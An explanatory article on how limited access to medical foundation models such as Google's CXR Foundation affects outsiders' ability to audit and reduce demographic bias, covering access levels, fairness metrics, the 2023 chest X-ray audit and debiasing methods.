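# How closed access to foundation models limits debiasing and auditing

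## What can an outsider do with a model at each level of access?

Developers of large AI models often keep a model on their own servers and let other people use it only through an interface. A hospital or a researcher sends in an input and gets back an answer, or a list of numbers that describes the input. They can still check whether the model works worse for women than for men, or for Black patients than for white ones. Fixing such a difference is harder, because several of the usual ways of reducing bias (debiasing) change the model's internals, which only the developer can access.

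Most of the models concerned are foundation models. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) introduced that term for a model trained on broad data and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Adapting a model costs far less than the initial training, or pretraining, so many products are built on a few foundation models. But Bommasani and colleagues observed that every adapted model inherits the defects of the model beneath it.

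### The parts of an X-ray classifier

CXR Foundation, a chest X-ray model from Google, takes in an X-ray and returns an embedding, a set of numbers that summarises the image. In the more detailed of its two formats, the embedding has 32 vectors of 768 numbers each, or 24,576 numbers in total, and none of them is labelled "fluid" or "female", for example. Google states in the documentation that the model makes no predictions or diagnoses on its own.

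Suppose a hospital wants to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). It collects a few thousand X-rays that radiologists have already labelled, obtains an embedding of each one, and trains a small classifier to predict the label from the embedding. This classifier is called the head, and the large network that produced the embeddings is called the backbone, or feature extractor. The backbone turns an image x into an embedding z = g(x; θ), and the head turns the embedding into a score p = h(z; φ), where θ and φ are their weights. If p is above some threshold, the classifier reports an effusion.

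Training searches for weights that make the average error on the labelled examples small. The hospital can train φ alone and keep the backbone's weights θ frozen, or it can fine-tune by training both. To adjust θ, the training procedure works backwards through the backbone's layers to compute a gradient, which measures how much the error would change if each weight changed slightly. An interface that returns only the embedding z doesn't expose the intermediate steps this requires, so its users can train any head on z but cannot change θ.

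The amount of accuracy lost this way varies a lot. Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2025) compared the options in *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis*, on the task of telling malignant nodules from benign ones in 6,163 patches from lung scans. They scored each option by its AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A linear head on a frozen backbone, with 131,329 trainable weights, reached 0.595. Fine-tuning all 46 million weights reached 0.900 and took about three times as long.

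That is one dataset, and a frozen backbone can do much better when its pretraining resembles the task. In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) tested Rad-DINO, a backbone built for chest X-rays. Plain linear heads on its frozen output reached an AUC of 0.908 for pleural effusion and 0.791 for pneumonia. The best head in the study reached 0.944 and 0.855, but it used features from four layers spread through the backbone, so a user who receives only the final embedding could not build it. Some of the gain may also come from the head's size, since it had nearly 38 million weights of its own.

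The method used to adapt a model can change its bias as well as its accuracy, and reducing bias does not always require updating the model's weights. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) reports an earlier comparison on pneumonia in which a linear head showed more bias than text prompts with no training. Two other methods showed less bias than either: LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the backbone's weights, and nearest-neighbour voting, which looks up the most similar labelled embeddings and works on frozen features.

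### The ladder of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts access into four kinds. With black-box access, people can send inputs and study outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's inner workings. White-box access is full access to the system, including its weights, activations (the intermediate values the network computes as it processes an input) and gradients, and the ability to fine-tune it. Outside-the-box access covers everything around the model, such as documentation, code and training data. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) keeps the four names but changes what some of them cover. The table breaks the four kinds into the specific things a developer might provide.

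| What the outsider gets | What they can observe | What they can change | Label in Casper and colleagues | Label in Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text or a label | The final answer | The input, and what they do with the answer | Black-box | Black-box |
| Output probabilities | How strongly the model favours each answer | The decision threshold | Grey-box | Grey-box |
| Embeddings | The features of each input | The head, and anything else after the features | Grey-box | Grey-box, by implication |
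| A provider-run fine-tuning service | Behaviour before and after training | The training examples, and through them the weights | White-box | Outside-the-box |
| Activations and gradients | Values at every layer, and what the output is sensitive to | Internal values during a run, and weights if the provider allows it | White-box or "de facto white-box" | White-box |
| Downloadable weights | The whole network | The whole network, for good | White-box | White-box |
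| Documents and training data | How the developer built the model, and from what | Nothing in the model | Outside-the-box | Outside-the-box |

With labels alone, the hospital learns that the classifier reported an effusion in one patient and none in another. With probabilities, it also learns that the scores were 0.52 and 0.48, and it can move the decision threshold to 0.45 if that works better, for all patients or one group.

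Access to embeddings is a bigger step, because the hospital can replace the developer's classifier with its own. It can also train a probe, a small classifier that tests what information an embedding contains. If the probe can predict a patient's sex from the embedding, that information is present. Researchers who audited a chest X-ray model in 2023 had this level of access. The label "grey-box" is a little awkward here, because it fits a language model, where an embedding is an internal value, but CXR Foundation's embeddings are the product itself.

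A fine-tuning service is hard to rank among the levels of access, because its users can change more of the model than someone with embeddings can, but see less of it. They upload examples, the provider runs the training, and they query the result. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes fine-tuning on one's own data as grey-box access, and fine-tuning with one's own loss function (the formula for the error that training tries to reduce) as white-box. An outsider who wants training to penalise a gap between groups directly needs to be able to set the loss function.

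Fine-tuning is the level of access most likely to be withdrawn. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new users on May 7, 2026, and on July 2 to organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until January 6, 2027. Models they have already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models.

With activations and gradients, an outsider can trace an input through the network and investigate which layer or image patch drove the score. A developer can offer this access without giving the model away. Casper and colleagues use "de facto white-box" for an arrangement in which outsiders can run any procedure they want on the model but cannot copy its parameters. According to their list of auditing techniques, this arrangement allows everything else that white-box access does.

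Copying the weights matters for some purposes because a downloaded model does not change, whereas a provider can alter a hosted one at any time. Brundage and colleagues listed updates during an evaluation, which invalidate earlier results, among the practical problems outside evaluators face.

Access to documents and data doesn't fit on the same scale as access to the model, because it reveals things that querying can't but doesn't let anyone run tests. For training data, Charnock and colleagues set out grades of access ranging from a list of excluded topics to a full numerical breakdown and controlled searches of the dataset. Their scheme is meant for people looking for dangerous capabilities, so at the middle grade outsiders learn how much of the data could help with things like weapons. Someone studying bias would want counts by sex, age and race, and would probably need the top grade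 to get them.

The colour names are less standardised than they appear in the table. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for the access of a company that holds the logs and prompts of a system it runs but cannot see the model's internals. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) notes that some people use "white-box" for access to only the model's raw output scores. When an audit report says "grey-box", it is worth checking what access the auditor had.

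According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), external researchers often depend on black-box access, while a developer's own teams may see everything. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of January 2026, outside evaluators of the most capable models rarely if ever received training data, model internals or even basic documentation. The level of access to a model can change, however. *Health AI Developer Foundations* (2024) describes two routes to Google's medical models, hosted research endpoints and open weights. Google Research's *Helping everyone build AI for healthcare applications with open foundation models* invited developers to download the X-ray, skin and pathology models and fine-tune them. Google now lists CXR Foundation as a legacy model with open weights.

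### Counting the difference between groups

Here are made-up results for the hospital's effusion classifier on 1,000 patients, 500 from each of two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Has effusion, classifier flags it (true positive) | 80 | 30 |
| Has effusion, classifier misses it (false negative) | 20 | 20 |
| No effusion, classifier flags one (false positive) | 40 | 45 |
| No effusion, classifier reports none (true negative) | 360 | 405 |

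The true positive rate is the share of ill patients whom the classifier flags. It is 0.80 in group A (80 of 100) and 0.60 in group B (30 of 50). The false positive rate is the share of healthy patients whom it flags, which is 0.10 in both groups. Youden's J is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, so it is 0.70 for A and 0.50 for B. A classifier that guesses at random has a J of about 0, and a perfect one has a J of 1.

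The equal opportunity difference is the gap between the groups' true positive rates, which is 0.20 here. The demographic parity gap (or statistical parity gap) is the difference in how often the classifier flags patients in each group, whether or not they are ill. It flags 120 of 500 patients in group A (0.24) and 75 of 500 in group B (0.15), so the gap is 0.09. Pitsiorlas and colleagues write the demographic parity gap as |Pr(f(X)=1 | A=a) − Pr(f(X)=1 | A=b)|, where f(X) is the model's decision and A is the person's group. For equal opportunity, they add the condition Y=1, meaning "truly positive", to both probabilities.

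Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any group. The classifier is right for 88% of group A and 87% of group B, so its worst-group accuracy is 87%. By this measure it seems to perform almost equally well for both groups, even though it misses two in five of the ill patients in B. Many debiasing papers avoid this problem by defining groups by both protected attribute and true label. The worst group is then the ill patients in B, with 60% accuracy.

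Which classifier looks fairer can depend on the measure. Effusion is twice as common in group A, so a perfect classifier would flag 100 patients there and 50 in B. Its demographic parity gap would be 0.10, worse than the flawed classifier's 0.09. In a real audit, Pitsiorlas and colleagues tested models that predict from census data whether a person earns over $50,000, comparing men and women. An ordinary model had a parity gap of 0.17 and an equal opportunity gap of 0.08. A version trained to equalise the rates of positive predictions had a parity gap of 0.004 but an equal opportunity gap of 0.32.

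### Measuring, explaining and repairing

Auditing for bias involves at least three activities that each require different access, though people often talk about it as one. Casper and colleagues make a similar split, listing finding problems, explaining a system's behaviour and debugging it among the separate goals of an audit.

To measure a disparity, an auditor needs the model's outputs and a good test set that includes each person's group and the right answer. The counts in the table above used only the labels that the models output. Richer outputs can reduce the number of queries needed. On one of the census models, which had a parity gap of 0.09 when the permitted maximum was 0.05, Pitsiorlas and colleagues needed an average of 2,349 queries to reach a verdict from labels, 2,157 from probabilities and 708 from logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities.

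Audits with richer outputs can use fewer queries, but they compare average scores, which are only a proxy for the decisions that a rule would normally govern. The saving was also uneven for equal opportunity. On the same model, the audit from probabilities needed 1,060 queries on average, compared with 2,711 from labels, but the audit with logits often ran out of queries without a conclusive result. On two models trained on a second dataset, with equal opportunity gaps of about 0.08, all three kinds of audit often ended that way.

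For this kind of question, the main limit tends to be the test set. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, found that data and computing power improved the precision of parity gap estimates more than access to the model's internals did, because the outputs already contain the information. In the hospital example, group B has only 50 ill patients, so its true positive rate of 0.60 has a margin of error of about ±0.14, which access to the backbone's weights would not reduce.

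The counts don't explain the disparity, because several causes could produce them. The backbone may have seen few patients like those in group B during pretraining, radiologists may have labelled their scans less reliably, or the head may have learned to use group membership as a shortcut. A probe can show that the features contain information about group membership, but not that a classifier relies on it. Gupta and colleagues tested how well they could recover a patient's race from different layers of Rad-DINO. AUCs were highest for the late layers, at about 0.95, and lowest for the early layers, at 0.86 to 0.88, yet heads built on the early layers had the largest performance gaps between groups. Testing whether a classifier relies on the information requires changing that part of the features and checking whether the predictions change. An outsider who has embeddings and their own head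 can try this on the head. Tracing how the backbone came to have those features requires access to its internals, its training data or both.

Documentation helps only partly here. Google's page for CXR Foundation lists three sources of training images: a public American dataset, a private one from Illinois and a private one from five hospitals in India. It gives no breakdown by sex, age or race, so nobody can use it to check the hospital's first suspicion. The page also puts the training set at 821,544 X-rays, but the three datasets add up to 893,588. Google may have held some images back for testing, but a reader can't confirm this.

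Repair depends on what the outsider can change and does not require an explanation of the failure. If the hospital receives scores, it can lower the threshold for group B until the classifier catches 80% of the ill patients in that group too, without learning why it missed them. This will also produce more false alarms in that group. If the hospital receives embeddings, it can retrain the head and give the patients in group B more weight. Conversely, an auditor with full documentation might establish that the pretraining data contained hardly anyone from group B but have no way to fix the problem. Retraining the backbone so that its features serve those patients better requires gradients and the ability to write new weights, and a hospital that receives only embeddings has neither.

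## What did the audit of a closed chest X-ray model find?

Google made CXR Foundation available to researchers in July 2022, as a hosted service that returned only embeddings. A year later, Glocker, Jones and two colleagues at Imperial College London reported in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (2023) that classifiers built on those embeddings worked less well for some groups of patients than for others. They also argued that withholding the weights made these gaps harder to fix. They measured the gaps directly but couldn't test that argument without the weights.

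### What Google had trained

*Simplified Transfer Learning for Chest Radiography Model Development* (Uddin and Sellergren, 2022) describes how Google built the model. Google first trained the network on ordinary images, then on more than 800,000 chest X-rays that software had labelled normal or abnormal using radiologists' reports. The X-ray stage used supervised contrastive learning, which pulls together the embeddings of images with the same label and pushes apart those with different labels. The network therefore learned to tell normal X-rays from abnormal ones rather than to recognise particular diseases.

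The approach was appealing because a head needs few examples. In *Simplified Transfer Learning for Chest X-ray Models using Less Data*, Chen, Nabulsi and colleagues (2022) trained a small classifier on the embeddings of just 45 X-rays. It detected tuberculosis with an AUC of 0.95, about as well as radiologists. In *Advanced AI Expands Possibilities of Chest X-Ray Classification*, a news article from the Radiological Society of North America, Sellergren acknowledged that there is "some loss of information" when the model compresses millions of numbers to a few thousand. The hope was to keep what matters most for diagnosis.

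### Looking for sex and race in the features

Glocker and colleagues used 127,118 X-rays from CheXpert, a public Stanford dataset, taken from 42,884 patients between 2002 and 2017. About 78% of the X-rays were of white patients, 15% of Asian patients and 7% of Black patients. The researchers used 76,205 X-rays for training, 12,673 for choosing between versions of a classifier, and 38,240 for testing. For comparison, they used a DenseNet-121, a widely used image network, which they had earlier trained end to end on the same training images, adjusting the backbone as well as the head.

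Glocker and colleagues first examined the features by running the test images through both backbones and applying principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of embeddings varies most. In a network trained to detect disease, ill and healthy patients should separate along the first few directions. They checked whether men and women, or patients of different races, did too.

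The researchers drew 3,000 patients, 1,000 from each racial group, and ran Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests, which check whether two sets of values could plausibly come from the same distribution. Three of the directions separated patients with pleural effusion from patients with nothing wrong. On each, they compared men with women and each racial group with the others, 12 comparisons in all. Ten showed a significant difference in CXR Foundation, compared with four in the DenseNet. Men and women differed on all three directions in CXR Foundation and on none in the DenseNet.

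A significant result here means that the groups differ, but not necessarily by much, because even a small shift can be significant with a thousand or more patients in a group. But Glocker and colleagues also saw clear shifts between men and women when they plotted the data.

Some of this is what one would expect from a general-purpose model. The first four directions account for 37% of the variation in CXR Foundation's features and 53% in the DenseNet's, so CXR Foundation's features probably hold more information that has nothing to do with the disease. (The text of the paper gives these as the shares for three directions, but the figures in its own table only add up to them if the fourth is included.)

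Some of the people who worked on CXR Foundation think a general-purpose model should hold this information. In *An intentional approach to managing bias in embedding models*, Kiraly, Park and colleagues (2024) argue that embeddings should ideally contain as much information as the original data. They think removing sensitive attributes from an embedding creates "a veneer of technical neutrality" over a system that may still be biased or work badly, and that bias should be checked for in the finished classifier. Glocker and colleagues partly agree. They write that biases in features are not necessarily a problem, so they went on to measure performance.

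### How well the classifiers worked for each group

The researchers trained three classifiers on CXR Foundation's embeddings: a single linear layer, a network with three hidden layers, and one with five. They set each classifier's threshold so that its false positive rate was 20% across all patients, then calculated Youden's J for each group.

The groups weren't directly comparable because Black patients in the test set were seven years younger than white patients on average, and 33% of their X-rays showed an effusion, compared with 41% for white patients. Glocker and colleagues therefore resampled the test set to balance race, age and how common each disease was. They report these J values for the DenseNet and the linear head.

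| Label and model | White | Asian | Black | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No finding, DenseNet | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| No finding, CXR Foundation | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Pleural effusion, DenseNet | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Pleural effusion, CXR Foundation | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart), DenseNet | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
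| Cardiomegaly, CXR Foundation | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung), DenseNet | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Pneumothorax, CXR Foundation | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

In the audit's best-known figures, performance was 10.7% to 11.6% lower for Black patients on "pleural effusion" and 6.8% to 7.8% lower for women on "no finding". The percentages are relative to each classifier's own average over the five groups, and the ranges cover the three heads. For example, the linear head's J on effusion was 0.44 for Black patients and about 0.50 on average, a drop of 11.6%. The DenseNet had the same two weaknesses, but the same calculation gives drops of only about 5% and 3%, so the gaps on CXR Foundation were a little over twice as large.

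The linear head caught 62% of the effusions in Black patients and 73% of those in white patients, while the DenseNet caught 72% and 78%. The threshold explains part of the linear head's gap, because the linear head also raised fewer false alarms for Black patients (17% compared with 21%). Lowering the threshold for Black patients would probably narrow the gap but not close it, since the AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, was also lower for them (0.81 compared with 0.84).

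The gap on "no finding" means something different, because a true positive there is a normal X-ray that the classifier labels as normal. The linear head correctly labelled 76% of women's normal X-rays and 82% of men's. It mislabelled abnormal X-rays as normal at similar rates, 21% for women and 19% for men. Women therefore had more false alarms than men, but only slightly more missed disease.

The abstract leaves out some results that complicate its findings. On pneumothorax, white patients had the lowest score, at 0.44 compared with 0.53 for Black patients. The test set had only 146 X-rays of Black patients with a pneumothorax, so that estimate is rough, and with the three-layer head the gap was only 0.03. On cardiomegaly, CXR Foundation did much worse than the DenseNet for every group, but the differences between groups stayed small. Its features clearly separated men from women, yet scores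 on effusion and pneumothorax were about the same for both sexes. Group differences in the features were a poor guide to which classifier would treat the groups differently.

### Did the frozen backbone cause the gaps?

Glocker and colleagues argue that fine-tuning the backbone might override its biases. Freezing it takes less data but leaves its features unchanged. If those features separate patients by race or sex, a prediction head trained on them will probably learn separate rules for each group, and it may pick up shortcuts from chance patterns in the training data. Users of CXR Foundation had to keep the backbone frozen, which ruled out debiasing methods that alter it. The researchers concluded that foundation models used for clinical decisions need to be "fully accessible and transparent".

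The results from the three heads give this argument some support. Replacing the one-layer head with one that had five hidden layers raised J for detecting effusion in Black patients only from 0.44 to 0.45, so a more flexible head didn't solve the problem. But Glocker and colleagues don't report trying to correct the heads, for instance by giving Black patients more weight in training. Any user with embeddings could have tried that, so the audit doesn't show how much of the problem an outsider could have fixed.

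The comparison with the DenseNet can't isolate the effect of freezing either, because the two models differ in several other ways. The DenseNet's backbone was trained on CheXpert, the source of the test images, while CXR Foundation's was trained on X-rays from other hospitals in India and the United States. Glocker and colleagues understood that more than 700,000 of these X-rays came from India, and thought this might have contributed to the racial gaps. The architectures and training objectives also differed. Any of these differences could have produced larger gaps even if Google had published the weights.

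To test the effect of freezing properly, one would train a head on a frozen backbone, fine-tune the same backbone on the same images, and compare the gaps. Nobody outside Google could do this with CXR Foundation in 2023. Glocker and colleagues wrote only that freezing may partly explain the differences they saw.

The auditors might have been able to run the test on another model. They wrote that chest X-ray models trained without labels were not publicly available, and cited Google work led by Shekoofeh Azizi as an example of such models. But in April 2023, five months before the audit appeared in a journal, Azizi, Freyberg and colleagues had published *Medical AI Research Foundations*, a repository of models connected with that work. Users needed credentials to access the models, and the terms of use, Google's *Medical AI Foundations Checkpoints*, describe them as intended for research,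 including fine-tuning classifiers for chest X-rays. The audit's experiments probably came before the repository, so the statement about availability may just have been out of date by publication.

Google had compared freezing with fine-tuning for accuracy, but not for fairness. Uddin and Sellergren report that small non-linear heads on frozen embeddings predicted both tuberculosis and severe COVID-19 better than a fully fine-tuned network. Chen and colleagues had only 528 X-rays for the COVID-19 task, on which the frozen approach reached an AUC of 0.75. Phuntsho and colleagues found the reverse on lung nodules, where full fine-tuning performed much better with several thousand images.

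The small dataset is a likely reason, since a large network can easily overfit a few hundred examples. CheXpert's training set is more than a hundred times larger than the COVID-19 one, so the result is weak evidence of what fine-tuning would have done in the audit. But it matters for small hospitals, because one with a few hundred labelled X-rays might sensibly freeze the backbone even if it had the weights. Its model would then inherit whatever biases the features have.

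### The model that Google later released

Google released weights for CXR Foundation in November 2024. Google Research said it did so because of feedback from users, many of whom had X-rays that couldn't leave their institutions or wanted to work towards clinical use. Google also allows commercial use.

The open model does not appear to be the network that Glocker and colleagues audited. *Health AI Developer Foundations* describes CXR Foundation as a set of three models with the same type of image backbone. One is the original, which Google keeps for "legacy support and comparison purposes". The other two, ELIXR-C and ELIXR-B, were also trained on the text of radiology reports. Google's *CXR Foundation* documentation dates the current version, 2.0.0, to August 2024, ten months after the audit appeared. Both types of embedding that this version offers are ELIXR embeddings.

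The training data seems to have changed too. Google now lists 485,082 X-rays from India, well below the 700,000 that Glocker and colleagues understood the original model to have used. It also lists MIMIC-CXR, a public dataset from a Boston hospital, which Uddin and Sellergren didn't mention among the original sources. Google may have carried over the documentation's mismatched total of 821,544 X-rays from the original model, for which Chen and colleagues gave the same number in 2022.

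If someone repeated the audit by fine-tuning the open model on CheXpert and found smaller gaps than in 2023, the improvement could come from the fine-tuning or from the new pretraining. To tell which, they would also have to test the new backbone frozen. Together, the two tests would answer the question that Glocker and colleagues raised, although for a different network.

The files are easy to get, since Google's *CXR Foundation model card* says that users only need to accept the terms of use and that requests are processed immediately. Fine-tuning the model may be harder. In a Hugging Face forum post, *Missing `serving_default` Signature in Google CXR Foundation ELIXR-C-v2 TensorFlow Model*, a user describes one of the downloads as a TensorFlow SavedModel, a format that packages the weights with the computation that runs them. The user couldn't run it with the official example code. Whether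 such a package can be trained further depends on what the developer included when exporting it.

Google's example notebooks show how to get started, train a linear classifier, search for images by text and classify images with text prompts, but not how to fine-tune the backbone. If someone deploys the model as a web service, Google's *CXR Foundation serving API* returns only embeddings, as before.

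By contrast, access to Google's CT model, CT Foundation, has narrowed. In 2024, researchers could use it only through a hosted research endpoint. Google now lists it as a legacy model without open weights and says that all its research endpoint programmes are closed. Outsiders who want to audit the model or debias its embeddings can no longer get new ones from that service.

### Gaps in models with open weights

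Later audits found similar problems in chest X-ray models that anyone can download. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, studied CheXzero, which learned from pairs of X-rays and written reports without disease labels. On 666 images from CheXpert, it was about as accurate as three radiologists or better, with an AUC of 0.938 for pleural effusion. But the share of ill patients it missed varied more between groups than the share the radiologists missed. Some of the reported P values are as small as 10⁻²⁰⁶, which is hard to get from 666 images and probably reflects heavy resampling of the same data. The gaps also appeared in much larger datasets. On MIMIC-CXR, the rate at which CheXzero classified abnormal X-rays as normal was around 20 percentage points higher for women aged 18 to 40 than for women over 80.

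Yang and colleagues had access to CheXzero's weights and trained a linear probe on its second-to-last layer. The probe identified female patients with an AUC of 0.92 and Black patients with an AUC of 0.78, whereas radiologists were barely better than chance at judging race. To reduce the gaps between demographic groups, the researchers added the patient's group to the text prompt. This helped with lung opacity but not with pneumonia, and it didn't use their access to the weights. That access would also have let them try fine-tuning, but they don't report doing so.

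They also compared CheXzero with a supervised DenseNet, much as Glocker and colleagues had done with CXR Foundation. CheXzero had the smaller gaps on MIMIC-CXR, the source of its training data, but the DenseNet generally had smaller gaps on datasets from other hospitals. This is a reason to be cautious about Glocker and colleagues' 2023 comparison, which used a single dataset that favoured the DenseNet.

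A later test of CXR Foundation itself gave a milder result. For a 2025 conference abstract, *Foundation Models Fail to Close Fairness Gaps in Medical AI*, Khosravi, Khosravi and colleagues trained classifiers on 243,331 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, using a conventional supervised network, CXR Foundation and the openly available Rad-DINO. They measured how often each classifier labelled abnormal X-rays as normal and compared the rates across racial groups. The difference between Black and white patients was 0.071 for the supervised network, 0.066 for CXR Foundation and 0.085 for Rad-DINO. The confidence interval for the supervised network, 0.055 to 0.088, contains all three numbers, so these results give no sign that CXR Foundation made the racial gap worse. However, CXR Foundation may have had an advantage. If the team used the newer version, its backbone had probably been trained on many of the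 test images, because Google lists MIMIC-CXR as training data.

Khosravi and colleagues narrowed the gaps by changing the labels, without fine-tuning a foundation model. The usual labels for these X-rays come from rule-based software that scans the radiologists' reports. When a language model extracted the labels instead, the racial gap fell to 0.054 for both the supervised network and CXR Foundation, and to 0.068 for Rad-DINO. CheXpert's labels also come from rule-based software, so labelling errors may account for part of the gaps that Glocker and colleagues measured. But Glocker's team used the same labels for both of its models, so such errors would not easily explain why the gaps were larger for CXR Foundation.

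## Which debiasing methods need to change the feature extractor?

Glocker and colleagues argued that a frozen backbone rules out some debiasing methods. *Debiasing Methods for Fairer Neural Models in Vision and Language Research* (Parraga, More and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 95 methods for vision and language networks alone. Researchers usually sort methods by whether they change the data before training, the training itself or the predictions afterwards. A hospital can't tell from these categories which methods it can use, because methods with the same aim can need very different access. Several methods also have a version that works on embeddings, usually with weaker results.

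### Where the gradient stops

The hospital's effusion classifier computes p = h(g(x; θ); φ), with backbone weights θ and head weights φ. To make it fairer during training, the hospital can minimise

J(θ, φ) = L(θ, φ) + λF(θ, φ)

where L is the average error, F measures the gap between groups, and λ sets how heavily the gap counts. Training moves each weight in small steps in the direction that lowers J. For the head, this takes only the embeddings, the labels and each patient's group. For the backbone, the chain rule splits the gradient into two factors, added up over patients i:

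∂J/∂θ = Σᵢ (∂J/∂zᵢ)(∂zᵢ/∂θ)

The factor ∂J/∂zᵢ is how much J would change if patient i's embedding changed slightly. The hospital can compute this factor because it owns the head. The factor ∂zᵢ/∂θ is how much the embedding would change if the backbone's weights changed slightly. Computing it requires the weights and activations of the backbone's layers, so the hospital can't do so with an embedding interface, which returns only zᵢ.

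Users can also estimate a gradient by changing a variable slightly and measuring the effect. Through an embedding interface, they can do this with the image x, but not with θ.

### Training against an adversary

Adversarial debiasing adds a second classifier, the adversary, which learns to predict a protected attribute such as sex from the embedding. Training adjusts the backbone so that this prediction fails while the diagnosis still works. If the adversary has weights ψ and error L_adv, the objective is

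min over θ and φ, max over ψ, of L_task(θ, φ) − λL_adv(θ, ψ)

Maximising over ψ makes the adversary as accurate as possible. Minimising over θ keeps the diagnostic error low and pushes the adversary's error up.

A gradient reversal layer lets a single backward pass train the adversary to predict sex and the backbone to hinder that prediction. The layer sits between the two and passes the embedding forward unchanged, but it multiplies the adversary's gradient by −λ on the way back to the backbone, as *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) describes. The adversary has to keep adapting as the features change, which may be why *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) gives it a learning rate five times higher than the encoder's.

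*AdFair-CLIP* (Yi, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) used adversarial training on a model that matches chest X-rays with radiology reports. The test set had 450 X-rays, balanced by race and sex, and the paper measured the equalised odds gap, the largest difference between groups in true or false positive rates. Between racial groups, the gap was 15.8 percentage points with ordinary training and 6.0 with adversarial training. It was 9.7 with DebiasCLIP, which freezes the backbone and adjusts only the scores that compare images with text. Between the sexes, the gap was 11.6 points with ordinary training, 8.7 with adversarial training and 10.0 with DebiasCLIP.

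The frozen method therefore achieved more than half of the improvement. But it leaves the embeddings unchanged, so the benefit disappears when someone trains a new head on them. In that setting, Yi and colleagues treat DebiasCLIP as equivalent to the ordinary model, which had a racial gap of 16.1 points, compared with 8.7 for the adversarially trained backbone.

These figures are rough. If the team divided the test set evenly, it had about 30 X-rays per disease in each racial group, so one patient would change a true positive rate by about three percentage points.

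A user who has only the embeddings can add a small trainable layer after the backbone and train it against the adversary. The layer can discard or rearrange information in the embedding, but it can't add information the backbone left out.

### Training for the worst-off group

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, replaces the average error with the error of whichever group is doing worst:

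min over θ and φ, max over q, of Σ_g q_g L_g(θ, φ)

Here L_g is the average error in group g, and the weights q_g are at least zero and add up to 1. The worst possible weighting gives the group with the highest error a weight of 1, so training minimises that group's error, as *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) explains.

In practice the weights shift gradually. After each step, the algorithm multiplies each group's weight q_g by exp(ηL_g), where η is a step size, and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. Suppose groups A and B start with equal weight and have errors of 0.3 and 0.7. With η = 1, group B's weight rises to 0.60 after one step and, if the errors stay the same, 0.69 after two.

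Group DRO doesn't need to change the feature extractor, so a user with embeddings can apply it to the head alone. *FairRSFM* (2026) does this with satellite images, using habitat types as the groups. Training then gives the most weight to the group with the highest loss, but the features stay the same.

Some methods keep the features fixed but still need access to the model's internals. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, adapted TabPFN, a foundation model for tables that predicts a label by comparing each new case with labelled examples. They trained only 8,320 of its parameters (0.016%), which affect how much each example counts. In a simulation where two minority groups each made up 5% of the training data, examples from the same group received 23% of the weight for the median minority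 case before adaptation and 56% afterwards.

These weights belong to the part of TabPFN that turns embeddings into predictions. A user with access only to the embeddings could build a similar component from scratch, but couldn't adjust the pretrained one.

### The same methods with and without weight updates

*FairMedFM* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared debiasing on frozen and adapted backbones, averaging results over one dataset each of chest X-rays, skin images and eye images. One set of tests trained a linear head on frozen features, and the other also adapted the backbone with LoRA, the small add-on to its weights. The study combined each set-up with group DRO, with an adversarial method called LAFTR, and with resampling, which gives each group equal representation during training. AUCs are in percent, and a higher equalised odds score means a smaller gap between the sexes.

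| Training method | Frozen: AUC for women / men | Frozen: equalised odds score | LoRA: AUC for women / men | LoRA: equalised odds score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.51 / 76.04 | 96.08 | 83.25 / 81.30 | 96.18 |
| Group DRO | 75.15 / 75.68 | 95.93 | 79.95 / 78.73 | 96.74 |
| Resampling | 76.01 / 75.45 | 94.65 | 84.32 / 82.46 | 95.65 |
| LAFTR | 76.15 / 75.69 | 95.13 | 80.08 / 80.70 | 97.87 |

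None of the three methods improved the equalised odds score when the backbone was frozen. Group DRO and LAFTR improved it when used with LoRA, but they also made the classifier less accurate for both sexes than ordinary LoRA training did. Both sexes still had higher AUCs than with any of the frozen-backbone classifiers. Resampling with LoRA raised the AUC for both sexes but made the equalised odds score slightly worse.

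Changing the weights most clearly improved accuracy, while its effect on fairness was small and depended on the method. In the benchmark, the AUC gap between the sexes also grew from 0.5 to 2.0 points when LoRA replaced the frozen backbone. But that gap is the difference between two averages. In the frozen tests, women had higher AUCs on the chest X-rays and men had higher AUCs on the eye images, so these opposite gaps may have cancelled out.

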